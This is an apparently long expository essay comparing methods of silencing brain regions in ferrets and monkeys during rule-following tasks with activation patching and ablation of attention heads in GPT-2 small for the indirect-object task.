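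Town, Poole and colleagues (2023), in *Reversible inactivation of ferret auditory cortex impairs spatial and non-spatial hearing*, used the second approach. They recorded 465 units (single neurons or small clusters) in two anaesthetised ferrets and compared responses to sound with and without blue light. Firing changed after a median of 2.5 ms, far faster than with any other method here, but the suppression was patchy. The light tended to suppress one group of 272 units, while firing rose very slightly in the other 193. About 60% of the first group, or roughly 35% of all units, individually showed a significant drop. Some of the excited units may have been the inhibitory neurons that the light was meant to activate.

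Suppression was also limited in depth. Of the units that the light significantly suppressed, 90% lay within 1.6 mm of the surface, while sound responses extended to about 2.6 mm. The problem is worse in large brains because the fibre has to light a wider area. The virus may also reach only a fraction of the target cells.

Town and colleagues had only one ferret that performed a task while light was delivered to its cortex. An electrical fault made the recordings from this ferret unusable, and a later implant failure prevented the team from checking its brain for the opsin. The evidence that its cortex was suppressed therefore comes from other animals, which were anaesthetised and received somewhat different light pulses. Cooling the same region in two further ferrets also impaired their ability to tell vowels apart in noise. This agreement considerably strengthens the evidence that suppressing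 the region caused the impairment, because cooling and light have different side effects.

Light also heats tissue, and heat alone can change firing. Town and colleagues argue that a change in firing within 2.5 ms is too fast for heating, which acts over hundreds of milliseconds or longer. This rules out heat as the cause of the initial drop. The argument is weaker for the end of a trial in the vowel task, where the light pulsed for nearly a second.

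The circuit may also counteract the intervention. In one experiment that Slonina and colleagues discuss, researchers used light to suppress a class of inhibitory neurons in layer 4 of the cortex. This should have raised activity, but neurons of the same class in downstream layers became more active within milliseconds and counteracted the change. When the light goes off, neurons released from inhibition can rebound, briefly firing above their normal rate. If the monkey has to respond just then, the rebound could cause the error. Gradually dimming the light reduces this risk, and recording after the light ends shows whether any rebound remains.

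### Choosing between the methods

Slonina and colleagues compare these methods with lesions and with chemogenetics, in which a drug acts on receptors that researchers have added to the target cells. They rate lesions high on "penetrance", an overall judgement of how thoroughly a method affects its target. The table below combines their comparison with figures from the experiments above.

| | Cooling | Muscimol | Optogenetics |
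|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | About 1 to 2 mm from the loop | Small, but spreads over time | Depends on the light and the opsin |
| Onset | Minutes | 10 to 20 minutes | Milliseconds |
| Recovery | Minutes, up to an hour for firing | Hours, with traces for a day | Usually milliseconds, with possible rebound |
| Passing fibres | At risk | Can be spared | Can be spared |
| Penetrance | Moderate | Moderate | Low to moderate |

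With any of these methods, more cooling, drug or light makes it more likely that the whole target is silenced, but also more likely that its neighbours are. Slonina and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers cooled primary auditory cortex and a neighbouring area, the dorsal zone, separately and then together. Only cooling both reproduced the full deficit in locating sounds that earlier work had attributed to primary auditory cortex.

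If the dose is too small, the part of the target that stays active may be enough for the task. Slonina and colleagues suggest that if the residual activity looks normal enough, the regions that receive it may process it as valid input even though it no longer carries information about the stimulus.

Changing the temperature of a cooling loop changes the volume it silences, and a layer of insulation can confine the cold to one wall of a fold. Cooke and colleagues used insulation this way in a monkey and kept the opposite wall warm enough to stay active.

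### Controls

A monkey with a cooling loop also hears the pump, feels the tubing and may notice the cold. Sham pumping, which runs the pump without cooling the brain, shows whether the noise, vibration and handling are enough to cause errors. Laboratories don't always use this control. In their control sessions, Town and colleagues connected the temperature sensors but left off the coolant tubes to keep the loops from clogging. This matched part of the handling but not the flow of coolant.

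Sham pumping can't reproduce the sensation of cold. Jeschke and colleagues noticed that their marmosets began to move about when the cortex cooled too quickly, so they slowed the flow until the animals no longer reacted. They also kept the pump outside the soundproof room. Experimenters can also cool a different region by the same amount. If the animal fails only when the target region is cold, discomfort is an unlikely explanation.

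The equivalent of a sham for muscimol is an injection of saline, salt water with no drug in it. It reproduces the needle damage, the pressure of the added fluid and the handling, so a deficit that appears with muscimol but not with saline comes from the drug. This comparison doesn't show where the drug acted, so researchers also inject the same dose of muscimol beside the target. If the deficit came from the drug spreading to that neighbouring site, an injection there should have at least as large an effect as one in the target. If it has little or no effect, spread to that site is an unlikely explanation, though the drug may have spread in a direction the researchers didn't test.

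The key control in optogenetics is to deliver the same light to animals given a virus that lacks the opsin gene, often with a harmless fluorescent protein in its place. Any effect in these animals comes from heat, the surgery, the virus, or seeing the flash. Town and colleagues also covered the connection to the fibre with opaque tape so that the ferret couldn't see the laser.

Animals also get tired during a session, and they lose interest in juice or water as they drink more of it. If the silenced trials always come second, fatigue can look like a deficit caused by silencing. Optogenetics deals with this best, because the experimenter can mix silenced and normal trials at random. Town and colleagues switched the light on for half of the test trials in nearly all their sessions. Cooling is too slow to switch between trials, but researchers can alternate cooled and control blocks. Soyuhos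 and colleagues ran eight sessions with a control block followed by a cooled block, and six more in which they repeated the pair. If performance falls, recovers and falls again along with the temperature, steady fatigue can't account for it. With muscimol, researchers usually have to alternate drug and saline across days.

The experimenter must also decide what to reward while the region is silent. If correct responses earn a drink as usual, this feedback may help the animal learn another way to solve the task. Rewarding silenced trials at random removes that feedback. But Slonina and colleagues warn that an animal that can tell which trials are silenced, by feeling the cold or seeing the laser, may change its strategy on them. Its errors would then look like the effect of silencing the region.

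## Cooling the frontal cortex while a monkey follows a rule

Stefan Everling, Stephen Lomber and colleagues at the University of Western Ontario used cooling loops to silence tissue in three areas of the frontal lobe while monkeys performed the antisaccade task. The dorsal anterior cingulate cortex lies in a fold on the inner side of each hemisphere. Areas 46 and 9/46d are next to each other in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, on the outer side. The loops for area 46 sat inside the rear of a fold called the principal sulcus, and those for area 9/46d rested on the surface just above it. Recordings show that all three areas contain neurons that fire differently under the two rules, so each area is a candidate for where the rule is kept.

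### The anterior cingulate cortex

For *Macaque anterior cingulate cortex deactivation impairs performance* (2019), Liya Ma and colleagues cooled the cingulate cortex in both hemispheres of two monkeys. The monkeys had to remember the current rule, which reversed without a signal.

Each session began with a 30-minute baseline. In cooling sessions, the researchers then cooled the cortex for 30 minutes and discarded the data from the first 4 minutes, when the tissue was still getting colder. In sham sessions, they ran the pumps for the second 30 minutes with no coolant in the loops. They ordered the cooling and sham sessions pseudorandomly. A monkey completed 12 or 13 blocks of trials under each rule in a typical session.

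Cooling always came after the baseline, when the monkeys were more tired and less thirsty. The researchers therefore had to compare two changes:

$$\text{effect of cooling} = (\text{cooled} - \text{baseline})_{\text{cooling sessions}} - (\text{control} - \text{baseline})_{\text{sham sessions}}$$

Reaction times show why it matters to subtract the change seen in sham sessions. Correct prosaccades slowed by 11.3 ms in cooling sessions, from 150.7 to 162.0 ms, but they also slowed by 7.2 ms in sham sessions, so cooling accounts for only about 4 ms.

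Accuracy fell in cooling sessions but not in sham sessions, a significant difference (F(1,764) = 18.0, p = 0.000025). F compares the size of an effect with the random variation in the data, and p is the probability of an F at least this large if cooling had no effect. Antisaccade accuracy fell (p = 0.00003), but prosaccade accuracy did not change significantly (p = 0.27). The large sample consists of blocks of trials, though, all from the same two animals.

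Ma and colleagues compared the first four trials after a switch with the next eight. Cooling lowered antisaccade accuracy in the later trials (p = 0.0006) but had no significant effect in the first four (p = 0.21). They conclude that the cingulate cortex helps maintain a demanding rule but isn't needed for switching to it.

A significant drop at one stage and a non-significant drop at another don't by themselves show that the two drops differ. Accuracy is also low just after any switch, because the monkey hasn't yet discovered the new rule, so cooling has less room to lower it further. Ma and colleagues acknowledge this possible floor effect. Their better evidence is how often the monkeys changed from one kind of eye movement to the other at each position in a block. During cooling, the monkeys still changed to the new rule within the first four trials. When the new rule was "toward", they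 had finished changing by the second trial, compared with the fourth at baseline. So cooling didn't delay the switch, though it may have slightly lowered accuracy just afterward.

Reactions slowed under both rules, but the evidence that cooling caused this is stronger for antisaccades. An analysis of individual blocks found extra slowing with the two rules combined (F(1,763) = 4.03, p = 0.045). When the team averaged over whole sessions, the extra slowing was clear for antisaccades (p = 0.005) but not for prosaccades (p = 0.30).

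The added antisaccade errors do not seem to have come from impulsiveness. Impulsive errors usually come early, but the mistaken glances at the light slowed during cooling, from 169 to 180 ms, almost exactly as they did in sham sessions (168 to 178 ms). The monkeys also did not fall back on always looking to one side. Ma and colleagues conclude that cooling weakened either the monkeys' representation of the rule or their ability to use it. A monkey may have known that it should look away but failed to make the effort.

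The team also recorded from the left dorsolateral prefrontal cortex with a grid of 96 electrodes. At baseline, rhythmic activity at 13 to 20 cycles per second was stronger before correct antisaccades than before correct prosaccades. On error trials the pattern reversed, so the activity matched the rule the monkey was about to follow rather than the one in force. Cooling the cingulate cortex reduced the difference between correct and error trials across a somewhat wider range of frequencies. This happened in the later antisaccade trials, where accuracy had also fallen.

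The cingulate cortex may therefore support a rule signal that the prefrontal cortex carries. Ma and colleagues point out that without the prefrontal recordings, they could easily have overestimated the cingulate cortex's role. They had no electrodes in the cingulate cortex, so they relied on earlier studies of cooling loops for evidence that cooling had silenced it.

### Two neighbouring prefrontal areas

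Hussein (2012), in *Differential Effects of Macaque Dorsolateral Prefrontal Deactivations*, cooled area 46, area 9/46d or both in two monkeys, always in both hemispheres. The task was again to discover and remember an unsignalled rule. Performance levelled off by about the sixth trial after a switch, so Hussein used trials 6 to 15 to measure how well the monkeys maintained the rule. The approximate accuracies at that plateau were:

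| Cooled | "Toward" rule | "Away" rule |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85% | 75% |
| Area 46 | 70% | 60% |
| Area 9/46d | 85% | 75% |
| Both | 85% | 60% |

Cooling area 46 impaired performance on both rules, while cooling area 9/46d alone had no effect on accuracy. Surprisingly, when Hussein cooled both areas together (bottom row), prosaccades returned to normal. Their error rate didn't differ significantly from the control sessions (p = 0.32) and was clearly lower than with area 46 cooled alone (p < 0.0001). Antisaccades remained impaired. Both monkeys showed this pattern.

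These results fit none of the simple arrangements. If the two areas' contributions added, cooling both would lower "toward" accuracy by 15 points, the sum of the separate effects, but the observed loss was about 0. The OR and AND arrangements don't fit either, because in both of them silencing a second part never improves performance. Cooling area 9/46d alone changed nothing, but the area must influence prosaccades at least while area 46 is silent.

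Hussein suggests that cooling area 46 weakens the monkey's hold on the current rule, and that cooling area 9/46d as well makes antisaccades harder to produce. A monkey unsure of the rule would then tend to make the easier response, looking at the light, which is correct under the "toward" rule.

This explains why prosaccades improved, but it should also have made antisaccades worse. Suppose the monkey has the rule in mind on a proportion $h$ of trials and always responds correctly on those. On the rest it looks at the light with probability $b$. Its accuracies are then

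$$A_{\text{toward}} = h + (1-h)\,b, \qquad A_{\text{away}} = h + (1-h)(1-b)$$

The two accuracies add up to $1+h$, whatever the value of $b$. A stronger bias towards the light therefore raises "toward" accuracy and lowers "away" accuracy by the same amount. If bias alone had raised "toward" accuracy from 70% to 85%, "away" accuracy would have dropped from 60% to 45%, but it stayed at about 60%. In this simple model, the monkeys have the rule in mind on 60% of trials normally, 30% with area 46 cooled and 45% with both areas cooled. The plateaus are approximate, but the monkeys seem to have used the rule better with both areas cooled than with area 46 cooled alone.

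One possible explanation is that area 9/46d works abnormally when it loses its usual input from area 46, and its altered output disrupts prosaccades until cooling silences area 9/46d too. Nobody recorded from area 9/46d in this experiment, so this is a guess.

The null result for area 9/46d also serves as a control for the effects of the pumps, which Hussein didn't run in the control sessions. Cooling area 9/46d took two pumps, as did cooling area 46, so noise or a feeling of cold probably didn't cause the errors when area 46 was cooled.

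Monkeys also looked away from the central spot before the light appeared more often during cooling. They did so on 9.4% of trials in control sessions, 23.1% with area 46 cooled and 25.8% with both areas cooled. Hussein excluded these trials from the accuracy scores. Monkeys broke fixation just as often with both areas cooled, when prosaccade accuracy was normal, so this problem probably didn't cause the prosaccade errors with area 46 cooled alone.

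### Remembered rules and visible rules

Hussein tested the same monkeys on separate days with a coloured central spot, to separate memory for the rule from the other steps in an antisaccade. For one monkey, green meant "look toward" and red meant "look away", and for the other the colours were reversed. The rules still switched after 15 to 25 correct responses, but the monkeys could now tell the current rule from the spot's colour on every trial.

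With this cue, normal accuracy was close to 100% for prosaccades and about 95% for antisaccades. Cooling area 46 slowed antisaccades (p = 0.01) but did not significantly increase errors under either rule. Cooling both areas also slowed antisaccades, and it made them less accurate (p = 0.02).

The cued and uncued tasks use the same lights and eye movements, and both require the monkey to resist the same reflex. If cooling area 46 had caused the errors by impairing vision, aiming or motivation, performance should have suffered with the cue as well. Only the uncued task requires the monkey to remember the rule from one trial to the next, so a deficit that disappears with the cue suggests that cooling impaired this memory.

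The cue also helps to distinguish holding a rule from storing what was learned in training. A monkey can use red to decide where to look only if it remembers what red means. The monkeys still responded correctly to the colours with area 46 cold, so the learned link between each colour and its rule must be stored elsewhere or in more than one place.

However, the two tasks differ in more than memory. Without the cue, the monkey has to work out the rule from its rewards, so a failure to learn from feedback could also cause errors. This seems unlikely, because the monkeys with area 46 cooled reached their lower plateau just as quickly after a switch. A greater worry is that a small impairment may not show in near-perfect scores, and the slower antisaccades suggest there was one. Hussein also ran fewer sessions with the cue than without it.

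*An Investigation of the Neural Mechanism* (Koval, 2012) reports a closer comparison. On every trial, two monkeys saw a spot whose colour signalled the rule, which varied at random from trial to trial. On half the trials, the colour stayed on the screen. On the other half, the spot turned yellow 500 to 700 ms before the light appeared, so the monkey had to remember the rule during that time. The trials were otherwise the same, and the monkeys performed both kinds in the same session.

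Koval cooled area 46 in both hemispheres. The monkeys made more antisaccade errors, and the increase was larger when they had to remember the rule. This suggests that area 46 helps hold the rule in memory, even over a delay much shorter than the gap between a reward and the next trial's light. But some impairment remained when the colour that signalled the rule was visible, so area 46 must do more than hold the rule.

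### Suppressing a glance or supplying the rule

An older account holds that the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex suppresses the automatic glance towards a light. People with damage there often look at the light in the antisaccade task when they should look away. The superior colliculus, a midbrain structure, sends eye-movement commands to the brainstem, and each half drives saccades towards the opposite side. On this account, the prefrontal cortex excites cells in the colliculus that inhibit the neurons that launch saccades.

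With area 46 cooled, Hussein's monkeys looked the wrong way on about 30% of prosaccade trials, where the rule was to look toward the light. That is roughly twice as often as normal. Losing a brake on looking at the light doesn't easily explain these errors, because it should make a monkey look at the light too often, which can't lower its score when looking at the light is correct.

Johnston, Koval and colleagues tested the mechanism directly in *Macaque dorsolateral prefrontal cortex does not suppress saccade-related activity*, an experiment that is also a chapter of Koval's thesis. They cooled area 46 in one hemisphere of three monkeys and recorded from 95 neurons in the colliculus. If the prefrontal cortex inhibits saccade neurons on its own side of the brain, cooling it should make those neurons more active, so saccades towards the opposite side should start sooner.

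When the prefrontal cortex was cooled on one side and the central spot stayed on during a prosaccade trial, the burst of activity that launches the saccade began at about 254 ms in the colliculus on that side, compared with 220 ms normally. Saccades away from the cooled side also started later. In the other half of the colliculus, neurons became more active before the light appeared, and the monkeys made more mistaken glances towards the cooled side. This suggests that the prefrontal cortex normally excites the saccade neurons on its own side.

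Two other methods support this reading. Koval cites an experiment in which injecting muscimol into one side of the same region also slowed antisaccades to the opposite side. The researchers had defended the suppression account by proposing that the drug somehow increased the region's output. That defence doesn't work for cooling, because cooling reduces output by blocking synapses. Electrical stimulation of the region sped up saccades to the opposite side.

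One-sided cooling has a drawback, however. The two halves of the colliculus inhibit each other, so weakening one side strengthens the other. Some of the errors might come from this imbalance and have nothing to do with the rule. Koval therefore used cooling in both hemispheres to look for effects on control of the task itself, and recorded from 34 collicular neurons during the trials with visible and remembered rules. A neuron's response field is the part of the visual scene that it responds to and directs saccades towards. The average firing rates, in spikes per second, were:

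| Trials and time of measurement | Visible rule, normal | Visible rule, cooled | Remembered rule, normal | Remembered rule, cooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Toward" rule, around the time the light appears | 19.2 | 11.8 | 16.1 | 10.3 |
| "Away" rule, around the time the light appears | 12.1 | 10.2 | 11.6 | 8.8 |
| "Away" rule, 100–200 ms after a light inside the response field | 17.7 | 29.7 | 26.9 | 42.5 |
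| "Away" rule, 100–200 ms after a light on the opposite side | 45.3 | 18.9 | 41.3 | 19.5 |

The top two rows show how the colliculus was prepared for each rule before the light could affect its neurons. Normally these neurons fired more under the "toward" rule. With area 46 cooled, the difference shrank from 7.1 to 1.6 spikes per second when the rule was visible, and from 4.5 to 1.5 when the monkey had to remember it. Neither remaining difference was significant. Activity fell under both rules, but further under the "toward" rule, so the colliculus had lost a signal that distinguished them. If cooling had instead released a brake, activity under the "away" rule should have risen to the "toward" level.

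The third row seems to fit the suppression account better. When the light fell in a neuron's response field and the monkey had to look away from it, cooling increased the activity that favours a glance at the light. The increase remained when Koval counted only correct trials, so it didn't simply reflect the extra errors. But cooling didn't change the neurons' initial response to the light. Their activity just didn't die down as it normally would.

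The bottom row suggests how this could happen without a prefrontal brake. In these trials the correct antisaccade goes into the neuron's response field, and cooling more than halved the neuron's activity in the same period. The two sides of the colliculus inhibit each other, so if the command to look away were missing, the command to look at the light would be less inhibited. When Koval aligned the recordings to the start of the eye movement instead of the appearance of the light, the burst that launches the saccade showed no effect of cooling, so the command to look away probably arrived late but at normal strength.

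Koval proposes that the prefrontal cortex first maintains the rule and then applies it by strengthening the signal for the correct saccade. On this account, a monkey glances at the light because the signal to look elsewhere arrives too late. The neuron recordings fit this better than they fit direct suppression, though they don't show whether the signal goes straight to the colliculus or passes through other cortical areas that control the eyes.

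*An fMRI Investigation of Preparatory Set in the Human Cerebral Cortex* treats suppression and excitation as alternative models and notes that both predict a difference in collicular activity between prosaccades and antisaccades. Finding that difference therefore isn't enough to settle the dispute. Silencing the cortex is more informative, because the models predict that collicular activity will change in opposite directions.

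### Holding, switching and applying a rule

Of the three areas, the evidence for holding the rule is strongest for area 46, because cooling it impaired performance on both rules when the monkeys had to remember them. Hussein also cites recordings in which neurons in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex kept distinguishing the rules between trials and throughout a block, as expected of a region that holds a rule. But the same results could occur if area 46 only relayed the rule. Another region might keep the rule between trials and send it through area 46, while a colour on the screen reaches the eye-movement system by a different route. Cooling area 46 would then impair remembered rules and largely spare visible ones, even though the rule was held elsewhere.

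In Koval's recordings, cooling nearly eliminated the difference in collicular activity between the rules, even while the colour was on the screen and the monkey had nothing to remember. If area 46 only held the rule across a delay, that difference should have remained. Area 46 probably also helps use a known rule to prepare the right eye movement, whether the monkey remembers the rule or can see it.

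None of the experiments showed that cooling impaired switching between rules. Hussein cooled area 46, area 9/46d or both, and found no significant change in accuracy on the trial after a monkey's first error under a new rule. The change was close to significant when the rule switched from "away" to "toward" (p = 0.07), so a small effect is possible. Another area might also have compensated for the cooled ones.

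The result for the cingulate cortex is more surprising. Ma and colleagues found that cooling it caused a clear impairment later in the block, whereas recordings had suggested that it would disrupt the first few trials. In the experiment that Hussein cites, the activity of cingulate neurons differed most between the rules just after a switch. The difference then faded, while in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex it stayed constant.

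It's less clear whether the cingulate cortex holds the "away" rule or helps the monkey apply it. Cooling left prosaccade accuracy largely intact, but this doesn't show that the monkey still remembered the "toward" rule, because a monkey tends to look at a light even without a rule. Cooling also slowed reactions, and one monkey stopped working altogether when its loops were colder. Both findings fit a role in effort or motivation, in which case the cingulate cortex would enable other areas to use the rule without holding it itself.

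Koval cooled the cingulate cortex while a colour showed the rule, but only in one hemisphere at a time. The monkeys made more saccades towards the cooled side, and their saccades to the opposite side were no slower than normal. These effects were weaker than those of cooling area 46, but Koval notes that the cooling loops may have missed the parts of the cingulate cortex that control the eyes. A better test would repeat Ma and colleagues' experiment, with both hemispheres cooled, and add a coloured cue on some days. If the antisaccade errors disappeared with the cue, that would favour the idea that the cingulate cortex holds the rule in memory. If they remained, the monkeys would be failing to apply a rule they could see.

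## How a component of a language model is removed or swapped

A language model's activations are numbers in a computer's memory, so a researcher can silence an attention head by overwriting its output with other numbers while the model runs. The hard decisions are which numbers to use and how to measure the result.

The sentence about Mary and John that Chen and colleagues used comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), in which Wang, Variengien and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification (IOI). The team looked for the circuit, meaning the set of connected components that produces this behaviour. Barez and colleagues count the study among those that extended circuit research to language models.

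GPT-2 small dates from 2019 and, with 12 layers of 12 heads, is very small by current standards. IOI also always requires the model to name the person mentioned only once, so it doesn't involve a switchable rule like "look away". But the study used nearly every step of the method, and researchers still rerun it.

### Overwriting one activation

The researcher first chooses a behaviour and a metric. For IOI, the usual metric is the logit difference, which here is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Wang and colleagues measured an average difference of 3.56 over 100,000 IOI sentences. A difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The right name had the higher logit in 99.3% of the sentences.

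*Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) reports a much lower figure. GPT-2 small preferred the right name only 57% of the time, and the paper concludes that the model can't do the task. Different test sentences may explain the gap. Either way, it helps to test the intact model on one's own prompts first, because ablation can't explain a behaviour the model doesn't show.

Next come two prompts that differ in one detail. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, uses "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to" as the clean prompt. The corrupted prompt changes the second "John" to "Mary", so the right answer changes from "Mary" to "John". The two have the same number of tokens, which lets the researcher match them position by position. The procedure is then:

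1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save its activations.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record the logit difference.
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one activation with the saved one. Everything later in the model recomputes.
4. Compare the logit differences from steps 2 and 3, then repeat with another activation.

Nanda patched the residual stream at every layer and position. In the early layers, the patch restored "Mary" only at the position of the changed name. Around layers 7 and 8, the position where patching worked moved directly to the last word. The effect had to start at the changed name, the only place where the prompts differ, and end at the last word, where the model produces its answer, so the informative result is the layers at which it moved. The experiment can't show how the model determines that a name should come next, because a name should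 come next in both prompts.

GPT-2 small also has a bias of about 1 logit towards "John" over "Mary", regardless of the sentence. Running each pair again with the names exchanged cancels this bias. Hussein similarly reversed the cue colours for one monkey.

### Normalised recovery

Logit differences vary between prompts and models, so researchers usually rescale them. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, use

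$$\text{recovery} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

where $LD$ is the logit difference. A score of 0 means that the patch did nothing, and 1 means that it fully restored the clean answer. Suppose the logit difference is 3.0 on the clean prompt and −3.0 on the corrupted one, so the denominator is 6.0. With invented results for three heads:

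| Head patched | Logit difference after the patch | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| A | −1.2 | 1.8 / 6.0 = 0.30 |
| B | −2.7 | 0.3 / 6.0 = 0.05 |
| C | −3.9 | −0.9 / 6.0 = −0.15 |

Head A does a lot to restore "Mary", and head B does little. Head C's clean output pushes the model further towards the wrong answer, "John". The scores needn't add up to 1, for the same reason that the effects of silencing single brain regions needn't add up.

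### How the metric changes the result

Head C might go unnoticed with another metric. Zhang and Nanda patched every head in GPT-2 small and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. Head 11.10 (layer 11, head 10, counting from zero) clearly worked against the right answer when they measured logit difference, but it was not detected when they measured the probability of the right answer. The corrupted prompt had already reduced that probability to about 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than that. The head's effect was −0.022, short of the −0.027 needed for detection.

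Probability also exaggerates some effects. Adding 2 to a logit multiplies the odds of that answer by about 7.4, which raises its probability from 0.1% to 0.7%, or from 30% to 76%. Two heads that add the same amount to a logit can therefore seem to have very different effects, depending on the answer's starting probability.

Heimersheim and Nanda point out that logit difference can also mislead. If a patch breaks the model so that both names get equal logits, the logit difference in the example above rises from −3.0 to 0. This counts as a recovery of 0.5, although the patch restored nothing. Checking the two logits separately reveals the problem.

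*Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) uses log probabilities instead of logits because the scale of raw logits can vary a lot between conditions. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend computing several metrics, which takes very little extra computation once the model has run. When the metrics disagree, they trust logit difference most.

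### What to put in place of an activation

Patching takes its replacement from another prompt. The four common kinds of ablation differ in what they put in, and so in what they test:

| Ablation | Replacement | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zeros | Does the behaviour survive if the component adds nothing? |
| Mean | The component's average over many prompts | Does the behaviour depend on what varies in its output? |
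| Noise | Random values, or activations computed from an input with random values added | Does the behaviour survive if the information is scrambled? |
| Resample | The component's activation on another real prompt | Does the behaviour depend on the details in which the prompts differ? |

Zero is an arbitrary value for a head's output, even though it seems equivalent to silence. Later components may rely on the head's average output as a constant, so setting the output to zero could disturb them even if the head carries no information about the task. Wang and colleagues got noisy results from zero ablation and switched to using the mean.

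The mean depends on the prompts used to compute it. Every IOI sentence repeats one name, so an average over IOI sentences would still contain the information that a name is repeated, which the model needs for the task. To remove that information, the team averaged over sentences with three different names, such as "Alice and Bob" followed by "Carol". They averaged within each sentence template, so the replacement kept the grammar.

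Researchers usually add noise to the embeddings of a few key words, a method made well known by work on tracing facts. Zhang and Nanda compared it with swapping names. Restoring four heads in layers 7 and 8 recovered the whole logit difference after a swap (1.04) but only about half after noise (0.49). Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the model into states it doesn't normally reach, and they recommend using real prompts where possible.

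Resample ablation uses real prompts and lets the researcher choose what to disturb. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda, swapping activations between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" finds components that distinguish the two people. It misses components that only represent that the answer should be a country, because their activations are the same in both prompts.

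### Breaking a good run and repairing a bad one

Patching can go in either direction. Noising puts a corrupted activation into a clean run to see whether the model loses the correct answer, which tests whether the clean activation is necessary. The corrupted activation need not contain random noise. Denoising puts a clean activation into a corrupted run to see whether the correct answer returns, which tests whether the activation is sufficient given what the rest of the corrupted run supplies. Restoring one head can bring back the answer "Mary" only because the rest of the model still processes the sentence and predicts a name.

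Noising and denoising can pick out different components, as they do in the OR and AND arrangements. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer promotes "Prize" when both words are present. The corrupted prompt consists of random words. Noising finds both the head and the neuron, but denoising finds only the neuron, because its clean activation already includes the head's contribution.

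Nanda regards sufficiency as much stronger evidence than necessity. That seems right if the question is whether a component carries the information. Sufficiency is less helpful for finding where the model worked out the answer, since a component that only passes along a result computed elsewhere can also be sufficient.

### Path patching

Overwriting a head affects every later component that reads from it. The head might promote "Mary" directly, or it might direct a later head that does. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to tell these apart. It measures the effect of one head, the sender, on a chosen receiver, which can be a later head's input or the final residual stream:

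1. Run the model on an IOI sentence and on a version with three unrelated names, and save the activations from both.
2. Run the IOI sentence again with the sender's output from the three-name version. Freeze all the other heads at their normal values, let the MLPs recompute, and save what now arrives at the receiver.
3. Run the IOI sentence once more, change only what the receiver gets, and let everything after it recompute.

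Because the other heads are frozen in step 2, the change can't reach the receiver through any of them. If the logit difference drops, the route from sender to receiver contributes to it.

*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) uses swapping to test a whole explanation of a model's behavior. The researchers feed the original text through the routes that are important according to the explanation, and a different text through all the others. If the explanation is complete, the model's predictions shouldn't change.

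One test of the method used induction heads, which help a model repeat earlier text. For example, after "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", GPT-2 predicts "athan". In the simplest account, which is widely accepted, an early head marks each token with the one before it, and a later head finds the token marked "N" and copies it. In a two-layer model, this explanation scored 28.2%, on a scale where 0% is no better than assuming that the induction heads don't matter. Adding routes through which other early heads pass on information about nearby tokens raised the score to 48.6%, which still left more than half of the effect unexplained.

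### The circuit for Mary and John

Wang and colleagues started from the model's output and worked backwards. Using path patching from each head to the final residual stream, they found that three heads, 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, strongly promote the right name. These name mover heads attend mostly to "Mary" and copy what they attend to. When the team simulated full attention to a name, that name was among the heads' top five outputs more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Two other heads, 10.7 and 11.10, lower the score of the name they attend to. The team speculates that they help keep the model from giving one name too much probability.

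The team then investigated why the name movers attend to "Mary" and not "John". They used path patching on the part of the name movers' calculation that sets what they look for, and found four heads in layers 7 and 8 that influence it. When the team patched these four heads, the name movers paid more attention to the first "John". The four heads normally reduce the name movers' attention to the repeated name, so the team called them S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John).

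The blocking heads depend on earlier heads that detect the repetition. Two duplicate token heads attend from the second "John" to the first. Two induction heads detect it in another way, using the output of heads that attend to the previous word.

Swapping activations also showed what information the blocking heads pass on, whereas ablation alone would have shown only that these heads matter. They could carry the name itself ("avoid John") or its position ("avoid the second name in the sentence"). The team built sentences that reversed one or both of these signals, and patched in the blocking heads' outputs from those sentences. The logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.77 with the name signal reversed, to −0.99 with the position signal reversed and to −3.16 with both reversed, so position matters more than the name.

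The full circuit has 26 heads, and it kept 87% of the model's logit difference when all the other heads were mean-ablated. A smaller circuit came even closer to the full model, so the 87% is less impressive than it sounds. The smaller circuit left out the two heads that lower the logit difference, along with the backup heads that copy names when the name movers are knocked out. Removing heads that lower the logit difference raises it, which can hide the loss of useful heads.

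In a harder test, the team removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model, then compared what was left. For the worst sets of heads they found, the two differed by as much as 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference, which showed that the circuit was incomplete.

A prediction from the circuit held up better. If the model relies on detecting repetition, repeating "Mary" should cause errors. The team inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the two halves of the prompt, so that both names occurred twice. The model then ranked "John" above "Mary" 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the rate was only 0.4%, so the added length wasn't the cause. The team concedes that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

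*From Correlation to Cause* (2026) also found the same three name movers again, in about seven minutes on an ordinary processor, by patching single heads at the last word. But the result depends on the prompts. Zhang and Nanda detected only one of the three when they corrupted just the second "John", while almost every version of the method found all three when they changed the first two names instead. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traced a separate circuit for each sentence and found that GPT-2's circuits depend strongly on the order of the names, so what is called the IOI circuit is partly an average over different kinds of sentence.

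### Larger models

Each patch needs its own run of the model, which gets expensive. GPT-2 XL has 1,200 heads, so patching each one at each position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 runs. Nanda's shortcut, attribution patching, estimates every effect at once from the gradient, which measures how sensitive the logit difference is to a small change in each activation:

$$\text{effect of patching } a \approx (a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{corrupted}}) \cdot \frac{\partial LD}{\partial a}$$

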